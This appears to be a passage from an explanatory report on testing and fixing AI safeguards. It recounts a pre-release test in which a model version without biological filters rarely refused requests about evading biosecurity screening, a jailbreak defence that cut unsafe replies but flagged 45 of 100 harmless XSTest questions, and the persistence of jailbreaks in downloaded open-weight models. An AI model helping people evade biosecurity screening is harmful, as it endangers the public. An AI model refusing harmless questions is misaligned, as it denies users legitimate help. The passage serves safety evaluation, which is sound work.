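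SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an example of part of this cycle. OpenAI gave SecureBio access to several versions of the model on October 26, 2026. One version, which lacked the separate filters for biological content, rarely refused requests in a benchmark about evading biosecurity screening. SecureBio delivered its preliminary findings on October 30 and received updated versions on November 6. The version supplied in response to the findings refused every request in the benchmark. All the versions with the full set of safeguards had refused throughout, so testing only the finished product would have missed the weakness.

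Rerunning the same benchmark was the right way to check that the failure was gone. But only a new search could show whether the fix was too narrow, as it was for one of the training methods that Zhang, Xiao and colleagues tested.

The check on harmless questions matters because a model can avoid harmful replies by refusing almost everything. Sheoran and Hao tested a defence that classifies each message and warns the target model when it detects a risk. The defence cut GPT-4.1-mini's unsafe replies at the fourth turn from 78.8% to 26.6%, but the classifier also flagged 45 of 100 harmless questions from XSTest. XSTest collects safe questions that resemble dangerous ones, so the false-alarm rate for ordinary patients would probably be lower.

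The cycle works best before release or on models that a company hosts itself. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is an open-weight model, so anyone can download and run it. If a tester finds a jailbreak after release, the developer can fix the next version, but people who have the old one can keep using it.
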